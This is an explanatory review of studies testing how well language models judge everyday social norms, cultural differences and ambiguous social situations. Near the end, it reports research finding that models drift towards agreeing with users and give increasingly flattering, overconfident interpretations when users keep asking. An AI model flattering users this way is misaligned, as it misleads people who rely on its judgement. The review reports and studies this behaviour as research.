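The table gives results for GPT-4.5 and for three models that the researchers queried in August 2025. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, while the models could use decimals, so the table also gives results with the models' answers rounded.

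| Model | Mean absolute error | Error, rounded answers | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Rounding makes little difference. GPT-5 had a larger error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates followed the differences between scenarios slightly better, explaining 91% of the variation in the human averages compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. The two measures can rank models differently because a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would match the differences between scenarios perfectly and still have an error of one point.

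### Predicting an average and giving an opinion

The models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half the country rates an act at 3 and the other half at 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 is perfectly accurate, while every participant is two points off, including those who know exactly how opinion is split.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but defend the comparison, arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they mostly report a shared standard rather than a personal preference. This is partly convincing, since someone who dislikes dogs can still know that bringing one to the park is fine. But only the models had a reason to move their answers towards the middle.

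*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same research group, then made the comparison fairer by having 320 people also estimate the average ratings of the 555 scenarios. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, treating an act as simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate an average. The models' advantage is therefore real, but some of it comes from using a numerical scale well.

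Models do less well under a different scoring method. In the journal version of their study, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2026), Nguyen, Watts and Whiting found that 25 of 35 models, most of them now old, scored below the human median. Respondents in this study only had to be on the same side as the majority. A person who rates an act 9 when the average is 7 loses two points of accuracy in the American norm study, but would lose nothing under a yes-or-no rule.

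### Errors that models share

When one model misjudged an American norm, the others usually erred in the same direction. The table shows each model's error on some of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 misjudged most. A minus sign means the model rated the act less acceptable than people did.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
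| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 | −1.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 | −3.35 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 | −2.63 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 | +2.38 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings reflected the negative sense of "mumble" and didn't account for mumbling being the least disturbing way to talk during a film. The error for reading in church is less consistent, because GPT-5 rated it higher than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at only about 2, perhaps because it treated this as a student ignoring the teacher.

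These scenarios come from a list of GPT-4.5's largest errors, so they are not typical. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Perhaps 0.1 of this correlation comes from the survey, because chance error in a human average affects every model's score in the same way. The rest suggests that the models learned similar things from similar text, although the researchers could not check this.

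Shared errors limit what can be gained by combining models. Suppose several estimators make errors of the same typical size s, with no general tendency to rate too high or too low, and any two estimators' errors correlate at r. The typical error of the average of n estimators is then

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If people's errors are uncorrelated, averaging 100 estimates cuts the error to a tenth. The four models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.49, so averaging all four would cut the error by about 21%, and averaging any number of similar models could cut it by at most about 30%. For mumbling at the movies, the four models' average is no better than a typical single model's estimate.

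The follow-up study found this pattern. Combining people improved accuracy greatly because each person had made different mistakes, while combining models improved it only a little. Groups that included both people and models did much better than groups of either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports a similar result on another task, where groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew, and mixed groups eventually did better than groups of only people or only models. Someone unsure whether a remark would offend would probably learn more by asking a chatbot and a colleague than by asking three chatbots.

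### The 2024 situational judgement test

In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) had already found that chatbots could match people on a test of social judgement. They gave five chatbots a German test about teamwork, in which test-takers choose the best and worst of four possible actions in each of 12 situations. In one situation, two team members argue over how to handle a shared task. The options are to bring in an uninvolved colleague as mediator, postpone the discussion, refute the other person's arguments until they give in, or insist on one's own solution.

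The correct answers were based on ratings by 109 experts and were not public, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised them. Each correct choice earned a point, and naming the best action as the worst, or the reverse, lost one, so scores could range from −24 to 24. A comparison group of 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, You.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 13.9.

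The applicants were a demanding comparison group because they were well educated and taking the test as part of a real selection process. But most were young men, and the test is short. Gemini and You.com's assistant were inconsistent, sometimes choosing an action as the best in one run and the worst in another. In one of the 12 situations, none of the five chatbots chose the best action in any of its ten runs, although 59% of the applicants did.

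The following year, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) reported in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that six models averaged 81% on five such tests. People had averaged 56% when the tests were first validated. All these models are now old, and the results matter mainly as early evidence that models can choose a sensible response from a list. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution that a chatbot with a high score may not itself behave in a socially competent way.

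### Predicting how others will react

A user may need to know more than whether an act is acceptable. Someone who has broken a norm often wants to know what will happen next. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested language models on this with NormReact, a set of 450 situations based on Reddit posts. In one, a man wears his friend's and his brother's underwear.

The researchers asked 871 Americans how the person who broke the norm and those who learned of it would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The possible reactions included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away. People's expectations depended strongly on how close the observer was.

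| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The six models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. They predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, though GPT-OSS and the three commercial models predicted more inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

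GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong and inappropriate as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them more leniently, so harsher judgement of the acts does not alone explain the error. The models could recognise a violation and still misjudge the reaction to it. They also underestimated how often the violator's family and close friends would feel ashamed or guilty themselves. These two feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people expected, but 4% to 11% of those the models predicted. A mother whose son has insulted a guest may well be more embarrassed than angry, and a model that predicts only anger would give him poor advice about what to say to her.

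Rai and colleagues also report how well the models predicted whether an observer would punish the person at all. They use the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the predicted punishments people also expected) with recall (how many of the punishments people expected the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average score was 0.48 for strangers, down from a score for close relations that the paper gives as 0.8 in one place and 0.69 in another. The score would fall somewhat even if the models were equally bad at judging every relationship. For example, a model that always predicted punishment would score 0.86 if people expected punishment in 75% of cases, but only 0.52 if they expected it in 35%. The models also predicted gossip and confrontation too often, which is better evidence of a harsh bias than the falling score.

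The human answers are also expectations, since nobody observed what the friends or strangers did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how severely others will react. If so, the models are even further from reality than their scores suggest. The researchers suspect that online text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance and that later training rewards decisive answers, but they did not test either explanation.

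### Harder questions about norms

*ZenGen* (July 2026) introduces SoMBench, a test of 3,481 questions about 284 social scenes. The questions cover beliefs and emotions, interactions such as negotiation, and norms. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest overall among 20 models, at 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 69.4% and GPT-5.5 at 69.1%.

The models did particularly badly on some of the norm questions, averaging 52.3% on recognising a norm and 54.9% on detecting a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.6% and 72.0% respectively. Detecting a violation includes judging how serious it is and whether it breaks a moral rule or only a convention. The researchers designed these questions to catch, among other mistakes, treating a breach of convention as a moral wrong, which resembles the harshness Rai and colleagues found.

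SoMBench was built to be difficult, which may explain the low scores of models that outdo nearly everyone at estimating American norms. About half of its questions are harder versions of earlier ones, and the researchers selected versions that models got wrong. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked that the questions could be answered. The ranking covers only models, so it does not show whether people would find the same questions hard.

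The form of the question also had a large effect. Models averaged 94.5% when choosing one answer but 55.6% when selecting every correct answer, where a partly correct selection earned no credit. A model that judges each of four options independently, with 86% accuracy, will get all four right about 55% of the time, so the lower score is compatible with fairly good judgement of each option. Still, a user's problem often has several parts, and a model that notices a joke is rude but misses that it was aimed at the boss has not understood the situation.

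### What a live conversation adds

A model that predicts the average judgment better than individual people do has learned a great deal about what a population finds acceptable. This is useful to someone who has just moved to the United States and wonders whether it's acceptable to eat on the bus. However, the evidence covers only one country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found much weaker results for differences among 90 societies.

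Even within one country, knowing the average opinion may not be enough to predict what one person thinks. GPT-4.5 beat every participant because each participant's ratings differed from the average by more than 0.68 points, so even a model that knew the exact average would miss each participant's own opinion by more than 0.68 points. The American average can only be a first guess, and a user who wants to know whether a particular mother-in-law will mind a dog at dinner needs information about her.

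In a conversation, nobody tells the model which behaviour matters, and the local rule may differ from the national one. *LoSoNA* (2026) tested this with 38 group chats, each with its own norm. With ordinary prompts, most models followed the norm in fewer than 37% of the chats, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 47.4%. Telling the models to pay attention to the group's norms raised the average from 33.2% to 46.1%. The hint greatly helped Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not help every model, so failing to notice the norm is only part of the problem.

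*SCENE* (2026) examined what six models did in group chats after they had broken a norm. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often if they had seen more examples of it beforehand, while the other four showed no clear sign of learning from examples. The models also complied much more readily when a group used informal address than when it used formal address. In Bangla, models tended to be too formal. In both cases, the models seem to have followed a habit more than the evidence they were given.

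The models corrected themselves 80.4% of the time when someone in the group criticised them directly, but only 61.4% of the time when someone mocked them by imitating what they had done. The researchers suggest that the models often did not recognise the mockery as criticism.

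## Testing knowledge of how norms differ between countries

A model that predicts American norms well may be poor at predicting how they differ from Egyptian or Japanese ones. People almost everywhere find talking in a park more acceptable than shouting at a funeral, so a model could give its American estimates for every country and still look fairly accurate in each. Researchers need ratings of the same behaviour from many countries to test whether a model can predict the differences.

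### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides such ratings. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating or flirting, with one of 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library or a bus. Each person rated a random selection of scenarios on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate (coded −2.5) to extremely appropriate (2.5). On average, 54 people in each society rated each scenario. The survey left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to satisfy local ethics reviewers.

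*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), the paper that presents the survey, concludes that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. Someone who moves abroad will usually find that an ordinary act is about as acceptable there as at home.

The remaining differences are systematic. Societies that give more weight to liberty and care than to purity and loyalty were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar, but the paper describes them as stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A model that has learned only that some countries are liberal and others conservative could therefore get some differences wrong.

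### Size and pattern

In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues, from the same research group, reported how well four models could estimate these ratings. They named a society and a scenario, asked for the average rating respondents there would give, and averaged five answers.

A model can misjudge how much societies differ in accepting a behaviour, or which societies accept it more. The compression ratio is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means the model makes societies look too alike. The correlation between the estimates and the survey averages shows whether the model gives higher ratings to the societies that are more accepting of the behaviour.

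The table shows one scenario in five invented societies, with estimates from two invented models.

| Society | Survey average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Each column averages zero, which keeps the formulas short. If h is a survey average and m is a model's estimate, then

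compression ratio = √(Σm² / Σh²)

correlation = Σmh / √(Σm² × Σh²)

For model A, Σm² is 0.40, Σh² is 2.50 and Σmh is 0.30. Its compression ratio is √(0.40 / 2.50) = 0.40 and its correlation is 0.30 / √(0.40 × 2.50) = 0.30. Model B halves every survey average, so its compression ratio is 0.50 and its correlation is 1.00.

Doubling model B's estimates corrects them completely. Multiplying model A's estimates by 2.5 brings the compression ratio to 1.00, but the correlation stays at 0.30 and the mean absolute error rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Even before this scaling, model A's error was the same as if it had answered 0 for every society.

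### Estimates for 90 societies

The next table gives the results for the four real models. The third column of figures shows how well a model's estimates followed the differences between scenarios within one society. The last column shows how many respondents the model beat at matching the average, as in the American study. Both columns give averages over the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents beaten |
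|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models predicted differences between societies less than half as large as those in the survey, and they only weakly identified which societies were more accepting. They did much better within a society, where knowing the worldwide pattern helps a lot, but they did not repeat the near-perfect American result. Claude Opus 4.6 beat 99% of respondents in one society and only 17% in another. The table does not rank the models fairly, because GPT-5 and Gemini wrote out intermediate reasoning and GPT-5.4 did not.

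Chance error in the survey explains little of the models' weak correlations. A model that gave the true averages would reach a correlation of about 0.90 with the survey figures. Correcting for this error, and for inconsistency in the models' answers, raises their correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. Within a society, the models spread their ratings 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so avoidance of extreme numbers does not explain the weak correlations either. Asking the models in local languages instead of English helped only modestly.

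The real models resemble model A more than model B. Their correlations are even lower than their compression ratios, and in that case stretching the estimates usually increases the squared error. Simply training a model to exaggerate national differences would therefore probably make its advice worse.

Eriksson and colleagues first noticed the compression in GPT-5's answers. On 13 April 2026, before querying the other three models, they preregistered two predictions, recording them and the rules for judging them so that they could not choose the best-looking result afterwards. One was that the whole 95% uncertainty range for the compression ratio would be below 1. This held easily, since the highest upper limit for the three models was 0.55. The other concerned which behaviours models would judge best. The researchers did not predict the low correlations across societies, but these were similar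 in all four models.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

Models were far more accurate about national differences for some behaviours than for others. The table shows GPT-5's results for nine of the 15 behaviours, averaged over the 10 situations. Some survey participants said what a person who disapproved of the behaviour would see as the main problem. The last column gives the share who answered "vulgar" among those who answered "vulgar", "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense".

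| Behaviour | Correlation across societies | "Vulgar" |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listening to headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 13% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The second preregistered prediction was that models would identify national differences better for behaviour that people call vulgar, even after controlling for how much societies differ on it. This held for all three models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about these differences, so the training text contains more evidence of them. For example, guidebooks often warn couples about kissing in public, but few discuss reading a newspaper in a restaurant.

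Models may instead be applying a crude scale from liberal to conservative countries, which would work fairly well for kissing and poorly for talking. The study cannot distinguish the two explanations, and 15 behaviours are too few to establish why models find some easier to judge. Either way, a traveller has more reason to trust a model about kissing on a pavement than about chatting on a bus.

### National development

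The models' estimates were also closer to the survey in more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues removed any general tendency to rate a society's scenarios too high or too low. The remaining error correlated with the United Nations' Human Development Index at between −0.52 and −0.77, depending on the model. This correlation alone does not establish that models know rich countries better because more of their training text comes from there.

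However, the developed societies' norms were also closer to the worldwide average, so a model needed less local knowledge to estimate them. Their ratings also differed more between scenarios, which suits models that spread their own ratings widely. Controlling for both properties removed most of the link with development, and left no clear link for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated (0.71) that the data cannot fully separate their effects.

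Eriksson and colleagues also calculated how much of a society's departure from the worldwide average each model reproduced, and the results are further evidence against a simple Western advantage. GPT-5 reproduced 38% in Asia and 25% in the West (38 societies, including all of Europe), while Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 44% and 29%. These regional averages are imprecise, but all four models did best in Asia. A model's estimates can therefore be closest to the survey in regions where it needs to know the least about how societies differ from the worldwide average.

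### NormAd and its "neutral" stories

Rao and colleagues made an earlier attempt to test many countries at once, using stories about etiquette. Each story has one of three labels: the behaviour follows a norm, breaks it, or does neither. They gave models either the exact rule, the country and a general value such as "hygiene in dining", or only the country.

In 2024, GPT-4 labeled 87.6% of the stories correctly when given the rule. The best models scored 51% to 56% when given only the country. People scored 91.6% when given the country and value, but on only 12 stories for each of three countries. Nobody tested people with the country alone. The models' low scores looked like evidence of a large gap in cultural knowledge.

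Much of that gap came from the third label, "neutral". *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined a corrected version of the test with 2,615 stories, 797 of them neutral. A story is neutral if it is paired with an unrelated rule. In one, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A model can recognize that the rule is irrelevant only if it is shown the rule. If it is shown only the country, "Peru", a sensible answer about the guest's manners counts as wrong.

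Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna 55.9%, hardly better than the models of 2024. Gemini got none of the neutral stories right and GPT-5.6 Luna got 1%. A model that misses every neutral story can score at most 69.5% (1,818 / 2,615). On the other stories, the published figures imply that Gemini was right about 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%. GPT-5.6 Luna also accepted many violations, recognising only 62% of them.

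Even a score of 94% does not show that Gemini knows how norms differ between countries. In one story set in India, Alice passes a plate of food with her right hand, and the correct answer is that this is acceptable. It would be acceptable in nearly any country, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about India. Stories in which someone breaks a local rule are more informative, as long as the same behaviour would be acceptable elsewhere. NormAd also judges each country's stories by that country's own rules. In the Global Study, by contrast, people in different countries rate the same acts, so a test based on that study can measure the differences directly.

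### GPT-4o and 512 versions of eight dialogues

Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025), in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, tested whether GPT-4o could spot a clash of norms between two people from different countries. They wrote eight short exchanges, four with a clash, and made 64 versions of each by varying the speakers' nationality, age and gender. GPT-4o had to say in one word whether a "cross-cultural violation" had occurred.

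The clashes came from two of the dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare countries. Power distance is how far people accept unequal power, and uncertainty avoidance is how strongly they prefer clear rules to ambiguity. The researchers chose speakers from the United States, Germany, India and Mexico because these countries have different combinations of high and low power distance and uncertainty avoidance.

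GPT-4o almost never reported a clash where there was none, but it detected only 35.9% of the intended clashes. It detected 67.2% of the clashes about power distance and 4.7% of those about uncertainty avoidance. Age and gender should have made no difference, but GPT-4o detected 46.9% of the clashes between two men and 34.4% of those between two women. It also detected 46.9% when both speakers were aged 40 to 59, but 25% when a younger person wrote to an older one.

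GPT-4o detected none of the clashes between people from India and Mexico. This could reflect a weakness with non-Western countries, which the researchers suggest may come from Western training data, but the type of clash could also explain it. India and Mexico differ mainly in uncertainty avoidance, so this pair appeared only in clashes that GPT-4o nearly always missed. If it had reported 4.7% of these clashes regardless of nationality, it would still have missed all 32 Indian–Mexican versions about one time in five.

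The eight dialogues are a weak basis for conclusions about cultural knowledge. In one, someone is reluctant to pitch an idea at a meeting, and the other person replies, "You shouldn't be so worried about it." Two colleagues from the same town could have had this exchange, so calling it a cross-cultural violation is debatable. In another, someone sees a possible mistake in a contract, and the other person refuses to question the human resources supervisor. When the researchers removed the nationalities from this exchange, GPT-4o reported a cross-cultural violation in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with only 38 of 64 versions that included them. It evidently reacted to the bluntness of the reply at least as much as to the speakers' nationalities.

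### What a country's average leaves out

The survey averages also have limits, because the Global Study recruited whoever its local partners could reach, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. Eriksson and colleagues checked whether the high share of students explained the models' poor results. Averages from students alone were almost identical to those from everyone, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30.

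This check is more reassuring about students than about people the survey hardly reached, such as elderly villagers. Where the Global Study overlaps with nationally representative surveys, the two agree fairly well about which societies believe more strongly in God (0.85) and which more readily accept divorce, abortion and homosexuality (0.73). No representative survey covers the 150 everyday scenarios, so some of the models' errors could be errors in the Global Study.

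Even a representative average hides differences within a country. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests that treat each nation as one culture, much as Oliver criticised Hall's country rankings.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found a good deal of such variation. They asked people in five countries to choose between following a local norm and allowing a personal preference, for example when a guest would rather not take off their shoes. Participants agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew of exceptions at home and had a simpler picture of life abroad. Models often matched the majority's choice, but their uncertainty correlated only weakly with how divided people were (0.24 at best).

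Averages also go out of date. The Global Study compared its ratings with a survey from the early 2000s in 22 societies. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and flirting had become less acceptable in most. Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of the scenarios. Always answering "more acceptable now" would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better.

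### Knowledge or stereotype

A model can do well on a test of matching a country's average by repeating a stereotype that happens to be accurate. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined this by having two small open models play individual respondents to a survey of attitudes in 30 countries, mostly European. When one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was given only a respondent's age and gender, its averages were unrelated to the real national averages (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement. The model's answers still reflected almost none of the differences between individuals within a country.

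Wang argues that a model's agreement with national averages cannot show whether it has learned what people in a country think or only what others say about them. He also found that when the answer scale had only numbers, the model often ranked countries backwards on questions where a high number meant disagreement. Labelling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. Eriksson and colleagues labelled the ends of their scale, so this mistake is unlikely to explain their results.

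Role-playing can also exaggerate national differences. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer surveys as people from named countries. When the prompt gave only the country, the models' answers diverged between countries by 184% to 501% of the divergence in human answers. This measure rises roughly with the square of the distance, so the simulated countries were about 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. With detailed personal profiles, the figure fell to between 14% and 59%, partly because the researchers did not adapt the profiles to each country. Like the compression ratio, the measure captures only the size of the differences, so a model could score 100% with the countries in the wrong order.

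*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that two Claude models and a Llama model treated a person's country as more decisive than it is. A model can make this mistake while also understating the differences between countries, which is the compression that Eriksson and colleagues found. Suppose the average answers in two countries are 4 and 6, and individuals typically differ from their country's average by 2 points. Country then accounts for 1 / (1 + 4) = 20% of the variation. If a model halves the gap between the countries, putting the averages at 4.5 and 5.5, but has individuals differ from them by only half a point, country accounts for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 50%.

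A user would notice the second mistake more than the first. Someone who asks whether an Indian colleague will mind a direct question should be told that Indians differ, and a model that treats Indians as all alike will sound too certain. Borah and colleagues found a related pattern in which models allowed personal preferences more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in how strict norms are, but it could also lead a model to treat a user in Seoul as less free to decline an invitation than one in Sydney.

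Researchers can reduce the risk of mistaking a stereotype for knowledge by testing behaviours on which the survey contradicts the common image of a country. They can also compare the model with a simple estimate that uses no language model, such as the average of the ratings from neighbouring countries. In Wang's study, this average ranked countries about as well as the best prompts did, and its typical error in estimating a country's average rating was less than a third of the model's. Researchers should conclude that a model knows Norwegian norms only if it at least predicts them better than the average of the Swedish, Danish and Finnish ratings does.

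## Testing whether a model admits that a situation is unclear

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answer with an expected one, so a lucky guess earns full credit. But people also ask assistants questions that nobody could answer from the evidence given. Suppose an employee writes that her supervisor was unusually cold in two meetings and asks why. The supervisor may be annoyed with her, worried about a budget or tired, and nothing in the message favours one explanation.

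A confident answer about an unclear situation is an error even if it turns out to be right. Suppose 100 employees send a model the same message about someone being cold to them, and in 60 cases the coldness has nothing to do with the employee. A model that tells everyone "It isn't about you" is right 60 times, but the message contains no more evidence for that answer in those cases than in the other 40.

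The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalises this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

"It certainly isn't about you": 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40

"There's a 60% chance it isn't about you": 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

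In a real case nobody knows the 60% either, which is one more reason not to sound certain.

### Interpretive closure

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, use the term interpretive closure for replies that present one reading of a situation as settled when the evidence allows several. They wrote 24 short questions, six each about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. In each, the other person's behaviour had several plausible explanations, and the user could not verify which was right. In March 2025, the researchers put each question once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Although they told the models in the instructions that the situation was ambiguous, by their count only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) left the interpretation open.

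In 20 replies, the model built on the user's suggested interpretation. One user described a woman who laughed at everything the user said all evening, then said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". In nine replies, the model replaced the suggested interpretation with a different one. One user worried that a teacher had a low opinion of a student. Claude's reply dismissed this as "reading too much into it" and suggested a different cause.

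Other kinds of closure were more common. In 63 replies, the model gave unwarranted advice that assumed one reading, and in 63 it used words such as "maybe" but still steered the user towards a single conclusion. Claude hedged in this way in 22 of its 24 replies, but gave unwarranted advice in only 16, compared with 23 for GPT-4o and 24 for Gemini.

These counts contradict the headline figure of nine replies out of 72 without closure. All of Gemini's replies, all but one of GPT-4o's and all but two of Claude's showed at least one kind of closure, so at most three can have been free of it. Nine replies gave no unwarranted advice, and the researchers may have counted those as free of closure.

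### Accounts in the first and third person

Half of the questions came from someone involved in the situation, such as an employee asking "Am I overthinking this?" The other half came from a bystander, who might report that a student finds a teacher distant and ask "What might be going on?" In the 36 replies to first-person questions, models adopted the suggested reading 13 times and replaced it with another 3 times. In the 36 replies to third-person questions, they adopted it 7 times and replaced it 6 times.

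The difference in adopted readings comes entirely from the questions about teachers and friends, where the counts were seven versus zero. For romance and work combined, they were six versus seven. Even overall, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The wording may also have contributed, because "Am I overthinking this?" invites reassurance, while "What might be going on?" invites a list of possibilities.

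*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gives better evidence that a model's judgement depends on whether it is talking to the person concerned. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged actions and opinions both independently and in replies to the user. In their replies, they moved towards agreeing with the user or taking no position. Taking no position differs from admitting uncertainty, because a reply that only says relationships are complicated does not give the user the possible explanations.

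### Is "ask your friend" a kind of closure?

The first author coded all the replies and discussed them with the team, but the paper reports no measure of agreement between coders. Other readers could easily disagree with some of the judgements. The phrase "a strong possibility", for example, leaves room for doubt, and someone might reasonably think an evening of laughter justifies it.

The criterion is also strict. In one case, a friend had not repaid a debt and might have forgotten or might be avoiding the subject. Gemini's reply leaned towards one explanation, then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" to clear up the ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues counted this as closure because the advice treated the problem as an awkwardness that the friends could get over. But a gentle conversation makes sense under both explanations and is probably the best way to find out which is true.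 The lean towards one explanation is a fairer reason to mark the reply down.

The study is good evidence that three models from early 2025 tended to favour one reading, but weak evidence of how often they misled anyone. It also has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a friend who heard the same 24 questions would jump to conclusions just as quickly.

### What happens when the user keeps asking

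Models can list several explanations when a user asks for them. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models 604 ambiguous social episodes and asked for a numbered list of plausible explanations. The models expressed high certainty in only about 5% of cases.

A scripted user then asked three more times, twice for a shorter interpretation and once for a clearer answer, without adding any facts about the event. The models' answers became more certain. A request for a clearer answer naturally produces a firmer one, so the researchers also sent that request without the earlier exchanges. The answers were more certain after the full conversation than after that request alone.

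Their explanations also became more favorable to the user. Fong and colleagues scored each explanation −1 if it was negative about the user, 0 if neutral and 1 if positive. They then multiplied that score by 1/3 for a possible explanation, 2/3 for a likely one and 1 for a highly certain one, so a likely explanation that was positive about the user scored +0.67. The average score rose from +0.04 in the first reply to +0.18 in the fourth. When the user had mentioned social anxiety, it rose from +0.05 to +0.23.

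The researchers suggest that the models may treat repeated questions as a sign that the user is unhappy with uncertainty. A worried user who asks four times may feel that the matter is becoming clearer even though the evidence has not changed. Another language model graded all the replies, and the study did not include the leading commercial models.

### Two acceptable pronouns, one answer

A model's probabilities can also show whether it treats a question as open. The model computes a score z for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

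p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)

The top of the fraction is the exponential of one answer's score, and the bottom is the sum of the exponentials for all the answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the Bangla pronouns *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the score for *apni* rises to 8, its probability becomes 99.9%.

Sijan and colleagues made this calculation for six models, using the log-probabilities of the letters that stood for the three pronouns. They compared 433 items with one acceptable pronoun to 157 items with two. If a model's probabilities reflected what speakers accept, they should have been spread more widely on the items with two.

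For five of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B), the median probability of the most likely pronoun was 1.00 on both kinds of item. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.54 on the items with two acceptable pronouns, but this model was also the least accurate on address terms, so the lower probability may only reflect general uncertainty.

When *apni* and *tumi* are both acceptable, the benchmark accepts either, so a model that puts all its probability on *tumi* gets full marks. Anyone writing a message has to pick one pronoun anyway, but this certainty becomes a problem when a user asks whether she may call a new colleague *tumi* and the model wrongly tells her that only *apni* is acceptable.

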